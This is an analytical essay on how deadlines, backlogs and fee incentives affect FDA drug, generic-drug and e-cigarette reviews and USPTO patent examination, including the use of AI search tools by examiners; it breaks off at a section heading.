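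In this model, the regulator can only approve a drug or keep waiting. The real FDA can also meet its deadline with a letter listing faults, so a reviewer with doubts doesn't have to approve the drug. For deadlines to cause bad approvals, there must be some reason to prefer approval to a letter. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, suggest several: agencies advertise how many drugs they approve, a rejection angers the company at once, and nobody sees the harm that a rejected drug would have done. This is roughly the opposite of the older claim that FDA staff fear a bad approval above everything else. Both pressures could exist in the same agency, and we can't determine from theory alone which is stronger in the last weeks of a review.

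### Approvals at the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that a drug not yet approved would be approved that month. They controlled for the number of FDA staff and for which large company had applied. The ratios below compare drugs under a deadline with drugs that had reached the same month of review before the 1992 law.

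| Drugs and deadline | Two months before deadline | Deadline month | Two months after deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, 6 months | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 12 months | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 10 months | 0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

A priority drug still under review in its sixth month was about 17 times as likely to be approved that month as it would have been before the law. When the FDA cut the standard deadline from 12 months to ten, the peak in approvals moved to the tenth month. This is strong evidence that the deadline affected the timing, because there is no reason to expect extra money and staff to produce a peak in one particular month.

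The ratio fell unevenly after the deadline. For priority drugs, it was still 11.1 in the seventh month, dropped in the eighth, and rose again to 9.7 in the ninth. The rise in the ninth month may reflect extended deadlines, since the FDA can add three months when a company submits major new data late in a review.

### What happened to those drugs later

The more important part of the study covers 337 new drugs that companies submitted after the deadlines began. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at any other time. They adjusted for the disease, priority status, the year of submission, the number of existing drugs for the same condition and the company's previous approvals.

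The drugs approved near the deadline had an odds ratio of 3.27 for a new boxed warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label, and 6.92 for withdrawal on safety grounds. They also had about 70% more safety alerts. There was no statistically significant difference in whether some dosage form of the drug had left the market.

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If 2% of drugs leave the market for safety reasons, the odds are 2/98, or about 0.020. Multiplying these odds by 6.92 gives 0.141, which corresponds to a probability of about 12%. The risk is therefore about six times as high, although the odds are about seven times as high. This gap is wider for more common events.

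Both estimates are very imprecise. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for boxed warnings and about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The interval for withdrawals is so wide because companies rarely withdraw drugs. At the 2% to 3% withdrawal rate that Philipson and colleagues found, 337 drugs would include only about seven to ten withdrawals.

With so few cases, a single data error can change the result a lot. Suppose 112 of the 337 drugs were approved near the deadline, and ten of the 337 were withdrawn, including eight from the near-deadline group. The unadjusted odds ratio would be 8.6. If a corrected date moved one of those eight drugs out of the group, the ratio would fall to 5.0, and moving two would lower it to 3.2.

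The comparison group is also mixed. Drugs approved well before the deadline were probably easy cases. Many of those approved long after it had gone through extra rounds of review, which gave the companies time to fix faults. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for these differences by matching similar drugs. The results varied somewhat with the method, but none of their checks showed significantly fewer safety problems among the drugs approved near the deadline.

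If the effect is real, one likely cause is a rush to finish the label, which tells doctors the dose and the risks. The FDA usually settles the label at the end of a review. In a 2003 survey by the inspector general of the FDA's parent department, FDA staff worried that deadlines left too little time for labeling and for consulting outside advisers. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA took fewer drugs to its public advisory committees once it had deadlines. A rushed label could explain a later boxed warning even if the FDA was right to approve the drug. It is a less convincing explanation for withdrawals.

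### The FDA economists' reply

The dispute began with an earlier paper, *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, which Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. The FDA said at once that it couldn't reproduce the results. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, called the difference between the two sets of data "considerable" and said that the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times were an unusual minority, which makes the two groups hard to compare.

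In *Time Enough for Safety*, a later response to the 2012 paper, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued that the 2012 data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables, which are factors that could affect both when a drug is approved and how safe it later proves to be. For example, a drug with worrying side effects might take longer to review and also cause more problems after approval, whatever the deadline. After correcting the data and adding other variables, the economists found no robust or statistically significant link between time pressure and later safety problems.

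This reply greatly weakens the 2012 result, particularly for withdrawals. But with so few cases, a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the reply doesn't show that deadlines are harmless. The economists were also defending their own employer, which is a reason to check their corrections but not to dismiss them.

A second study from the same group has a similar limitation. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, looked in the FDA's reviews for information that might have predicted later safety problems. Of just over 200 drugs, 11 left the market for safety reasons and 30 received new boxed warnings, as RAPS reported. Approval close to the deadline didn't predict either outcome, but priority review and having a boxed warning from the start did.

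Schick and colleagues concluded that reviewers can't foresee these problems and so might not be able to avoid them with the data they now have. That conclusion goes too far, because the study tested facts that are easy to count, such as the size of the clinical trials. A reviewer with more time might notice something in the file that can't be counted.

The study by Downing and colleagues supports the other side. They counted withdrawals, boxed warnings and FDA safety communications, and found 1.9 times as many among drugs approved within 60 days of the deadline, with a confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05. According to a BMJ blog, 52 drugs were in this group. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so the result is almost entirely about warnings. They also found less than half as many events among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days. This suggests that fast review is not dangerous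 in itself, although the FDA may have reviewed the most straightforward drugs fastest.

Drugs approved near a deadline probably receive somewhat more safety warnings later, but it isn't clear how much of this the deadline causes. There are too few withdrawals to support a firm conclusion about them, so the figure of 6.92 is unreliable. These comparisons also don't show whether deadlines are bad for patients overall, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the benefits of faster approval may outweigh the harm.

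### The December rush

Regulators seem to hurry even when no official deadline is near. Cohen and colleagues collected 3,312 American drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. December accounted for 18.64% of the total, more than twice what an even spread across the year would give. The December share was 15% in the United States and 21% elsewhere.

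Cohen and colleagues know of no regulator with a yearly quota that would explain this. The FDA reports its approvals by fiscal year, but that year ends in September. Approvals also rise at the end of each month and before holidays. The United States has a surge in the week before Thanksgiving that the other countries don't, and the Asian regulators have one before Lunar New Year. The most natural explanation is that people like to finish pending work before a break.

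Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved that year. The gap was larger in years when regulators left more of their approvals until December. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, the drugs approved that month had about 10% more reports each.

Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations. December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or in how they worked, which suggests that regulators weren't simply leaving the hardest cases until last. The reports are raw counts, so a widely used safe drug can collect more of them than a rarely used dangerous one. But the December gap remained after the researchers accounted for the number of American prescriptions.

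Companies might also time their weakest applications to arrive when reviewers are busiest. Cohen and colleagues checked this by adding six or ten months to each American drug's submission date to work out when a decision was due. They found no surge in drugs due in December, and no more adverse effects among those drugs than among others. This makes strategic timing unlikely, but it is also a problem for their own explanation, because if the December rush does harm, drugs due that month should be more exposed to it and do at least slightly worse. The estimate is too imprecise to tell whether they do, with a plausible range from about 40% fewer adverse-effect reports to 30% more.

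The holiday results are another reason for caution. American drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving had more than twice as many reports as others, which seems far too large a difference for a few hurried days to cause. Lunar New Year should make no difference in the United States, and it didn't for total reports, but the paper's appendix shows a statistically significant increase of roughly two-thirds in reports of deaths for American drugs approved the week before it. A few drugs with very many reports can probably produce an apparent effect in almost any week. The December and month-end results are more believable because they rest on many more drugs, but the evidence for a surge in approvals is much stronger than the evidence for harm.

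Cohen and colleagues roughly estimated how many deaths the December rush causes each year. They multiplied 77 December approvals a year in the United States and the EU by 1,200 adverse-event reports per drug, and counted 20% of the result, about 18,500 reports, as excess. In the American data, 7.6% of reports involve a death, so the estimate is about 1,400 deaths a year. Other assumptions gave estimates of up to 9,000.

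These figures are very uncertain. A report records only a suspicion that a drug caused a death, and many deaths caused by drugs go unreported. The figure of 77 approvals also looks too high, because the whole sample averages only about 44 each December, even with Asia included. Using 44 would cut the estimate to about 800 deaths.

Cohen and colleagues admit that even an accurate count of deaths wouldn't show whether the rush does more harm than good, because they couldn't measure how much patients gained from the drugs. If regulators are normally too cautious, a laxer review could be an improvement, but there would still be no good reason to relax the standard only in December.

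### Smoothing the flow and looking twice

Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to spread decisions more evenly, for example by limiting a month's approvals to twice the average of the previous 11 months. This limit would do little at the FDA, because December has 15.07% of American approvals and the other months average 7.7%, which puts December just under the limit in a typical year. It would have more effect elsewhere, because December there has nearly three times as many approvals as an average month. A limit could also cause a drug to miss its review deadline, since one due in December might have to wait until January.

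The second remedy is a "holding tank". Drugs approved in a busy period would get one more look, perhaps in early January, before they went on sale. This would take up reviewers' time and delay good drugs by a few weeks, but it would catch some mistakes before patients were exposed to them. If the agency also re-reviewed a random sample of drugs approved in quiet months, it could find out whether its rushed decisions are worse. That comparison would be better evidence than a handful of withdrawals.

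A simpler safeguard is to let reviewers miss some deadlines. The FDA's 90% goal already allows one application in ten to run late, and in 2008 officials said they had authorised managers to miss a deadline if necessary. This works only if managers save the extra time for doubtful cases. When applications increase faster than staff, ordinary cases also run late and use up the allowance needed for doubtful ones.

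## Patent examiners: hours per application and fees for grants

Patents offer much better evidence than drugs on how much harm a rushed review does, because regulators withdraw too few drugs for researchers to tell. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) decides hundreds of thousands of applications a year and allots examiners a set number of hours for each one. Supervisors assign applications roughly at random within groups of eight to fifteen examiners who cover the same technology, so examiners with more time and those with less get similar cases.

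An examiner searches for prior art, meaning earlier patents and publications that describe something similar, and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious. The examiner must give a reason to refuse a patent. Unlike a drug company, which has to prove its case, a patent applicant gets the patent by default if the examiner runs out of time before finding a fault.

### Fewer hours, more grants

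Examiners spend about 19 hours on an application on average, including the search, the written decisions and the replies to the applicant's arguments. Each promotion cuts that allotment by 10% to 15%, because the office expects senior examiners to work faster. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, an early version of a study they published in 2017, used these promotions to see what happens when the same person gets less time. They followed about 9,000 examiners through 1.4 million applications that the office closed by July 2012. Their model is roughly

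chance of a grant = examiner's baseline + year effect + pay-grade effect + experience effect

The model gives each examiner a separate baseline and compares their decisions with their own earlier ones, so promoting examiners who were always generous doesn't distort the result. The table shows the hours allotted for applications in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the estimated rise in the grant rate across all fields. GS stands for General Schedule, the federal pay scale.

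| Grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (points) | Same, with separate experience effects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

The office granted 68% of all the applications in the study, so even the smaller increase of 10.8 points is large. It is also the safer estimate. Grant rates rise by nearly 8 points between an examiner's first two years and the next two, when many early promotions happen, and the larger estimate may include some of that rise.

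Frakes and Wasserman calculate that if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner, the patent office would issue 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year. That range uses the larger estimates, and using the smaller ones would roughly halve it.

Examiners also seem to search less when they have less time. Between GS-7 and GS-14, the share of cited prior art that came from the examiner rather than the applicant fell by 4 percentage points, from an average of about 55%. The share of rejections that were for obviousness fell by a similar amount. These rejections take especially long to write because the examiner usually has to combine several documents and explain why the combination would have been obvious. Rejections for lack of usefulness or unsuitable subject matter, which need no search for prior art, didn't fall.

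The extra patents appear to be weaker. Owners must pay renewal fees to keep a patent in force, so they tend to drop the ones that aren't worth the money. Patents issued by GS-14 examiners were about 22 points less likely to be renewed at four years than those issued by GS-7 examiners, and 42 points less likely to be renewed at eight years.

The eight-year figure is too large for extra grants alone to explain. If the grant rate rises from 53% to 72%, then 19 of every 72 patents, or about 26%, are extra. Even if owners renewed all the other patents and none of the extra ones, the average renewal rate would fall by only 26 points. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size. A lapsed patent also isn't necessarily invalid, since an owner may stop renewing a valid patent if nobody buys the product it protects.

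### Could something else explain it?

Experience is unlikely to explain why examiners grant more patents after a promotion. An earlier study by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found that longer-serving examiners grant more patents, but it mostly compared different people at one time, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. When Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners over time, the grant rate jumped at each promotion and eventually drifted down while the examiner stayed in the same grade. Examiners who had spent nine years or more at GS-14 had a grant rate about 7 percentage points lower than when they first reached that grade. If experience or laziness caused the jumps, the rate should have kept rising between promotions. Pay is also an unlikely cause, because examiners get raises within a grade too, when their hours don't change.

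Lighter supervision is harder to rule out, and it probably explains part of the later increase in the grant rate. Junior examiners need a senior colleague's approval, and the last two promotions in the table let them sign more decisions alone. In the more cautious estimates, those two promotions raise the grant rate by 5.8 percentage points and cut only 4.1 hours from the time for an AI application. All the earlier promotions together raise the rate by 5.0 points and cut 17.6 hours.

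Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rise at the earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in oversight. They add that supervision could explain the pattern they found only if supervisors relaxed at each promotion and then gradually tightened up again. They accept that informal oversight may loosen throughout an examiner's career, so exactly how much of the rise in grant rates is due to shorter review time remains uncertain.

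### What more time would buy

In February 2010, the office gave all examiners two more hours per application. *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2020) found that the drug patents it studied were more likely to be valid after the change. This supports the time explanation, because examiners got the extra hours without being promoted, although other things at the office could have changed that year.

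Their study focuses on secondary drug patents, which cover features such as a dose or a way of taking the drug. These patents can delay cheap generic copies after the patent on the active ingredient expires. Right after a promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary patents that appeared valid fell by 10 percentage points, and it took about a year to recover. Promotions had no such effect on patents for active ingredients. A chemical structure is easier to search for, so examiners probably already had enough time to examine those patents.

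Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving examiners 50% more time would make secondary drug patents 10 percentage points less likely to be invalid. If the patent office did this for one year's applications, generic competition would begin about a year sooner for each of 19 drugs, or 18.5 years sooner in total. They estimate that the savings on lawsuits alone would be at least nearly double the cost of the extra hours, and that the overall economic gain from lower prices would be a similar multiple of that cost.

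This partly answers Lemley, who argued in 2001 that so few patents ever reach a court or a licensing deal that it is cheaper to examine those few closely and let the rest through. His argument is still reasonable for patents that nobody will use, but it is weak for drug patents, because one bad patent can keep prices high for everyone who needs the drug. The estimates rest on indirect signs of validity and what Frakes and Wasserman call back-of-the-envelope sums, so they don't justify more time for every application, but they do suggest adding hours where examiners are short of time and mistakes are expensive.

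### Fees that depend on the decision

The patent office's managers may have a financial reason to tolerate too many grants. Congress made the office almost entirely dependent on fees in 1991. By fiscal 2011, an application cost about $3,600 to examine, but a large company paid $1,090 up front. If it won the patent, it owed $1,510 for the grant and renewal fees of $980, $2,480 and $4,110 over the next twelve years. Small applicants paid half as much.

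A refusal therefore left the office about $2,500 short. At average renewal rates, a grant to a large company would bring in later fees of roughly

$1,510 + 0.85 × $980 + 0.63 × $2,480 + 0.44 × $4,110 ≈ $5,700

which turns the loss into a gain of about $3,200.

In *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (2013), Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the patent office's funding affected its decisions. Grant rates change over time for many reasons, so they compared the changes across technologies. Before the reform, owners renewed about 94% of semiconductor patents at four years but only 62% of patents on amusement devices, so the office could expect more renewal fees from a semiconductor grant. If those fees influenced decisions, grant rates for technologies with high renewal rates should have risen relative to the others after 1991.

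The grant rate rose by 5.9 percentage points more for each additional 10 percentage points in the renewal rate. It also rose by 6.4 points more for large companies, which pay full fees, than for small applicants. The half-price fees that Congress created to help small inventors may therefore have made the office less willing to grant them patents.

In about half the years studied, Congress diverted some of the fees to other government programmes. The effect of a 10-point difference in renewals was about 10.5 points in the years after 1991 when the office could keep its fees, and 3.4 points in the years of diversion. This strongly supports a financial motive, since extra grants are worth less to an office that can't keep all the fees.

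Frakes and Wasserman also found a larger bias when the office was short of money. They conclude that its leaders were trying to pay for examination rather than expand the agency. This finding about money is less secure, because in the comparison based on renewals it loses statistical significance once the model accounts for diversion, although it holds in the comparison of large and small applicants.

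Semiconductors and computing changed greatly in the 1990s, and a shift specific to those fields could be mistaken for a response to fees. The two groups of technologies weren't already diverging before the reform, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. It is also unclear how a budget problem facing the patent office's leaders would influence individual examiners, who don't receive the fees.

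The FDA, by contrast, keeps its application fee whatever it decides. A review body that expects a surge should charge close to the full cost of review on submission, so that its income doesn't depend on its decisions and the money arrives with the work. At the 2011 rates, 100,000 extra applications from large companies would have cost the patent office about $360 million to examine and brought in only $109 million up front. A $3,600 upfront fee could deter small inventors, but public money could cover a discount for them without reducing what the office earns from their patents.

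A financial reserve also helps the office keep examiners when fee income falls. David Kappos, who ran the office from 2009 to 2013, says in *Written Testimony of David J. Kappos* (2026) that it had no reserve when fee income fell in 2009, so it froze hiring and suspended training. By May 2010 it had lost 127 examiners that fiscal year and replaced nine. Congress gave the office the power to set its own fees in 2011, and it has since built up a reserve. Kappos wants Congress to renew that power. If the bias toward grants is worst when money is short, the reserve also helps keep examination rigorous.

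### The backlog in 2026

The backlog of unexamined applications grew from 522,149 in 2018 to a record of about 838,000 in January 2025. The patent office has responded by giving examiners less time, according to Sughrue Mion's *USPTO Update* (2025), a law firm's summary. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published in November 2026, reports that examiners must now review more applications, with less training and more use of AI search tools. By August 2026, the backlog had fallen to about 756,000.

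The office presents this as a turning point. In April, USPTO (2026) announced that, for the first time in nearly a decade, it was issuing more first decisions in a fiscal year than it received new applications, and that it was exceeding all its targets for legally correct decisions. But the backlog is shrinking much more slowly than planned. Squires (2026), the office's director, told Congress that he aimed to cut it from 788,229 to about 688,000 during fiscal 2026. With about a month left, it had fallen by roughly a third of the planned 100,000.

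Applicants aren't getting answers sooner yet. The average wait for a first decision rose from 20.5 months in January 2025 to 22.2 months in February 2026. Some of this rise could be due to examiners clearing very old applications, because the average covers only applications that have just received a first decision. However, GAO found that the wait for a final decision had also increased, by 11% since January 2025.

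USPTO's *Patents data at a glance* counts only applications waiting for a first decision in its headline backlog, so the figure also leaves out rework. After a final rejection, an applicant can pay for another round of examination by filing a request for continued examination. Law360's *USPTO Is Seeing A Rise In Continued Examination Requests* reports that these requests have risen sharply, partly because examiners are getting through new applications faster. Some of the work has therefore moved from the published backlog to a later queue.

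GAO expects the backlog to stay above the office's long-term goal of 599,000 applications until at least 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. Annual attrition rose from 2.9% in fiscal 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal 2025 and has stayed there. Recruits can't quickly replace the lost output because a GS-7 examiner gets nearly twice as many hours per application as a GS-14. The office therefore needs about two new examiners for each senior examiner who leaves. The examiners' union and former officials told GAO that heavier workloads could drive more people out.

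The earlier studies suggest that cutting hours will produce more bad patents, but this will be hard to tell from the grant rate alone. The new leadership has also relaxed its approach to which kinds of invention qualify for a patent, which could raise the rate by itself. The office's internal checks may not show the effect reliably either, since GAO concluded in 2025 that supervisors' quality reviews probably overstate how well examiners perform. IPWatchdog's *GAO Says USPTO Falls Short on Oversight, Patent Quality Efforts* (2025) reported that the nearly 50 examiners in GAO's focus groups overwhelmingly said output quotas drove their evaluations.

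### AI-written applications and AI search

AI-written applications don't appear to have caused the US backlog. The office received about 475,000 applications in fiscal 2025, only 2% more than the year before. That total doesn't show how many applicants used AI, or whether AI made their applications longer or harder to examine. Fiscal 2025 also ended two months before the jump in Japanese filings.

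The patent office grants applications by default. If applications doubled and the same examiners had to keep up, they would have half as long for each one, about the same cut as between GS-7 and GS-14. The more cautious estimates suggest that the grant rate would rise by about 11 percentage points, so the number of patents would more than double. The real effect could be worse, because the office normally cuts the time per application only for examiners who have earned promotion.

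AI search tools could help with the work that examiners seem to skimp on when time is short. Examiners of design patents, which protect a product's appearance, now use a tool called DesignVision in every search. USPTO's *Strong progress continues on design patent examination* (2026) reports that the design backlog fell 28% from January 2025 to May 2026, to 62,166. The wait for a first decision dropped from 16.9 months to 14 during the fiscal year. These figures don't separate the tool's effect from that of any changes in staffing or workload. They also measure only speed, so they don't show whether examiners find more of the relevant earlier designs.

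Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said in October that AI agents could shorten review to one year, according to *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026). By Little's law, a one-year average at the present filing rate would require no more than about 475,000 applications in progress. There are already about 280,000 more than that in unexamined applications alone.

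Faster search will improve rigor only if examiners keep some of the time it saves. If a tool saves three hours and the office cuts the time allotted per application by the same amount, examiners have no more time than before to build an obviousness argument from what they find. The office could measure the effect by giving a new tool to randomly chosen groups of examiners first, then having independent reviewers repeat a sample of searches from every group. GAO found in 2025 that the office had never evaluated the outcomes of seven of its 14 pilot programmes.

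## Mass filings: generic drugs and e-cigarettes

The FDA has already dealt with two surges of applications. By 2012 it had thousands of undecided applications for generic drugs, which are copies of brand-name medicines. In 2020 e-cigarette companies asked it to authorise more than 6.5 million products. Unlike the patent office, the FDA doesn't approve anything by default, but a rejected company can usually fix its application and resubmit it.

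### Clearing the generic-drug backlog

The maker of a generic drug doesn't have to repeat the brand-name company's trials. It has to show that its copy delivers the same amount of the same active ingredient in the same time, that the label matches and that its factory can make the drug reliably. In March 2012 the median review took about 31 months, and more than 2,500 applications were waiting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generic Drugs and GDUFA Reauthorization*.

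Congress passed the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments (GDUFA) that July, 20 years after it approved fees for new drugs. The FDA now charges for applications, factories and technical files on active ingredients, and in the first year it also charged for applications in the backlog. Pink Sheet's *As GDUFA Launch Nears, Is Sitting In The Backlog More Appealing?* reported an unusually large number of submissions before the fees began, probably because companies expected the backlog fee to be less than half the fee for a new application.

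On 1 October 2012, the FDA's backlog contained 2,866 applications for new generics and 1,876 requests to change approved ones, according to its *Performance Report to Congress for the Generic Drug User Fee Amendments* for fiscal 2017. The agency promised a first decision on 90% of them within five years. It set no deadlines for applications that arrived in the first two years, which gave it time to recruit. It hired 1,192 people in three years. The targets then tightened from 60% of fiscal 2015 applications within 15 months to 90% of fiscal 2017 applications within ten months.

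The table shows the FDA's progress. The last column covers 1,854 applications that had waited more than ten months when the programme began. A final outcome means an approval or a withdrawal by the company.

| End of fiscal year | Backlog applications with a first decision | Long-delayed applications with a final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 31% | 21% |
| 2014 | 60% | 41% |
| 2015 | 80% | 58% |
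| 2016 | 94% | 71% |
| 2017 | 98% | 78% |

The FDA reached its 90% target in June 2016, 15 months early, even though companies submitted 5,283 new applications over the five years rather than the 3,750 it had planned for. Money from user fees helped a great deal. GAO's *Generic Drug User Fees* (2017) found that the programme's spending from fees tripled from $121 million in fiscal 2013 to $373 million in fiscal 2016.

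But a first decision can be a rejection, and after five years, 416 of the 1,854 long-delayed applications still had no final outcome. Gaugh made this objection for the industry's trade association in *Statement by David Gaugh, Senior Vice President, Sciences and Regulatory Affairs, GPhA*, and estimated that the median time to approval had grown from 30 months in 2011 to 48 months. Some of that growth comes from clearing old applications, because each approval of one adds a very long wait to that year's figures.

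GAO measured review time by the year of filing, which avoids this problem, and found that it fell from 28 months for fiscal 2012 applications to about 14 for fiscal 2015 ones. The FDA's reported fall in average approval times, from 1,189 days for fiscal 2013 applications to 624 for fiscal 2015 ones, is misleading. By September 2017 the agency had approved only 75 of the 502 applications from fiscal 2015, and those were the quickest.

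The longer record is less impressive. In the last three months of 2025, the median approval came about 26 months after the FDA accepted the application, according to the FDA's *Generic Drugs Program Monthly and Quarterly Activities Report*. That is only about five months shorter than the 2012 figure, although the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. Yet the agency now meets its deadline, usually ten months, for about nine in ten first reviews.

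### One application, three reviews

Rework explains much of the gap between a ten-month review and a 26-month approval. GAO's *Generic Drug Applications* (2019) found that the FDA approved only 12% of 2,030 applications in the first round of review in fiscal 2015–2017. That includes tentative approvals, which mean that the drug is ready but a patent or other exclusive right still blocks its sale. The generics that won approval in fiscal 2013–2017 took an average of three rounds. At that rate,

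100 applications × 3 rounds = 300 reviews

An agency that can do 300 reviews a year would therefore finish only 100 applications. If it cut the average to two rounds, it could finish 150, as many as if it had hired 50% more reviewers. These figures somewhat overstate the burden, because a first round usually takes ten months and later ones take three to ten. If each later round needs half as much work as the first, the 100 applications need the equivalent of 200 full reviews.

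Approving more applications in the first round helps less than one might expect. If 12% pass at once and the average is three rounds, the other 88% must need about 2.27 more rounds each:

1 + 0.88 × 2.27 = 3

Helping companies understand a rejection can reduce the number of reviews more than helping them avoid one. If the first-round approval rate rose to 25% and nothing else changed, the average would fall only to 1 + 0.75 × 2.27 = 2.7 reviews per application, or 270 for 100 applications. If the rate stayed at 12% but every rejected company fixed all its faults on the second attempt, 100 applications would need only 188 reviews.

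Many of the faults are in the product or its manufacture. GAO examined 26 applications that failed in the first round and found that 356 of their 435 remaining faults concerned drug quality. Some companies also have a reason to file too soon, since the first to apply for a generic can sometimes win 180 days as its only seller. The FDA approved 6% of applications for first generics in the first round, compared with 14% of those without priority status. First generics may be harder to get right, but a trade association told GAO that companies rush them. A company that rushes its application keeps its place in line, and reviewers have to do the extra rounds.

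### Stricter acceptance and earlier advice

The FDA can refuse an incomplete generic drug application before a full review, as it can with new drugs. *State of Generics 2025* (Murphy, 2025) lists the main reasons for refusal as incomplete data on how long the drug stays stable, doubts about whether the formula matches the original, and an unfinished application form. Refusals keep reviewers from starting on incomplete files, but they don't remove many applications for good. In fiscal 2013–2017, the FDA refused 725 applications on technical grounds and received 606 resubmissions after such refusals.

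The completeness check is also a poor predictor of which applications will fail later. GAO found that the FDA approved, in the first round, 12% of applications it had never refused, 10% of those it had refused once and 8% of those it had refused twice. The last group had only 26 applications, so even this small difference is uncertain.

Advice may have done more. By 2019 the FDA had issued 993 new or revised guides on how to develop and test particular generics. It also began telling companies about faults halfway through a review, so they could fix them in the same round. GAO compared two applications with similar faults, 31 in one and 32 in the other. In the first, the reviewers clearly explained how to fix the faults, and the company fixed them all and won approval. In the second, the reviewers' comments were vague, nine faults remained and the FDA rejected the application. Two cases can't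 prove much, but clearer comments would take very little effort to try.

First-round results have improved since then. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the agency approved or tentatively approved in the first round 158 of 687 applications it had accepted in fiscal 2023. That is 23%, almost double GAO's figure. Companies also seem to have learned what a complete application looks like. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *OGD director touts drop in refuse-to-receive determinations* that refusals fell from 12.2% of applications in fiscal 2018 to 3% in fiscal 2025.

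Murphy's figures suggest that total rework has also fallen. In fiscal 2020 the FDA issued 2,010 rejections and 909 full or tentative approvals, or 2.2 rejections per approval. By fiscal 2025 the ratio was 1.4.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to better advice or stricter acceptance rules. New applications fell from 865 to 600 a year over the same period, and the companies that stopped filing may have been the weaker ones. Reviewers' requests for more information rose from 4,277 to 5,354, so some of the rework probably now happens during the review round. Murphy also reports that about 40% of applications from both fiscal 2018 and fiscal 2022 won approval within two rounds, which suggests little progress between those years.

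Most approved applications still need rework first. Only 137 of the 689 full approvals in fiscal 2025 came in the first round, according to Lachman Consultants' *Full FY 2025 OGD Statistical Report Issues* (2025). At the end of December 2025, 1,326 applications were waiting for the FDA. As with patents, counting only these leaves out a lot of rework, because another 1,260 were waiting for companies to respond to a rejection.

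The FDA says the proposed fee agreement for 2028–2032 again aims to reduce the number of rounds. It would also change how the agency meets with applicants (Eglovitch, 2026, *GDUFA IV*). Congress has to renew the programme before it expires at the end of September 2027.

### Applications for millions of e-cigarettes

The FDA extended its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes in 2016, when many were already on sale. To keep a product on the market legally, a company has to show that the product is appropriate for the protection of public health. The FDA weighs the benefit to smokers who might switch to the product against the harm to people, especially teenagers, who might start using nicotine because of it. The agency repeatedly postponed the application deadline until health groups sued and a federal court ordered it to set an earlier one. The final deadline was 9 September 2020. If a company applied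 by then, its product could generally stay on sale for up to a year during review.

More than 500 companies applied, and one firm, JD Nova Group, accounted for about 4.5 million of the 6.5 million products. Such numbers are possible because each combination of flavour, nicotine strength and bottle size counts as a separate product. A company with 200 flavours, five strengths and four sizes has 4,000 products, and it can reuse nearly the same text for all of them.

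The surge in e-cigarette applications brought the FDA no extra money. Fees on other tobacco companies pay for all of the agency's tobacco work, and GAO notes that it has no authority to charge e-cigarette makers. The FDA had 1,228 tobacco staff in fiscal 2021. If each worked 2,080 hours a year, spending one hour on every product would have occupied all of them for two and a half years.

The FDA instead screened applications in stages. At the acceptance stage, staff checked that an application covered the right kind of product and included the basic documents. At the filing stage, they checked whether it had enough content for a scientific review. In August 2021 the FDA refused to file JD Nova's applications for 4.5 million products.

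For flavoured products that got past filing, reviewers first looked for a randomised trial, a study that followed users over time, or similarly strong evidence that the flavoured product helped adult smokers quit or cut down more than a tobacco-flavoured one did. If the application had no such evidence, the FDA denied it without completing the rest of the review. It issued the first of these denials on 26 August 2021, for about 55,000 products from three companies. Two weeks later, it had denied more than 946,000 products.

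| Position on 9 September 2021 | Products | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to file JD Nova's applications | 4.5 million | 69% |
| Denials for flavoured products | 946,000 | 15% |
| Other actions, including refusals of incomplete applications | about 600,000 | 9% |
| No decision yet | about 450,000 | 7% |

The last two rows are estimates based on the FDA's statement that it had acted on about 93% of the applications. The agency had resolved applications for about six million products in a year, but those left included the biggest brands, which had far more evidence to read. On 19 October 2022, more than two years after the deadline, over 50,000 tobacco products were still on sale awaiting a decision. GAO cites a report in which the inspector general of the FDA's parent department blamed the delay on trouble hiring and keeping staff.

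### The fight over the denials

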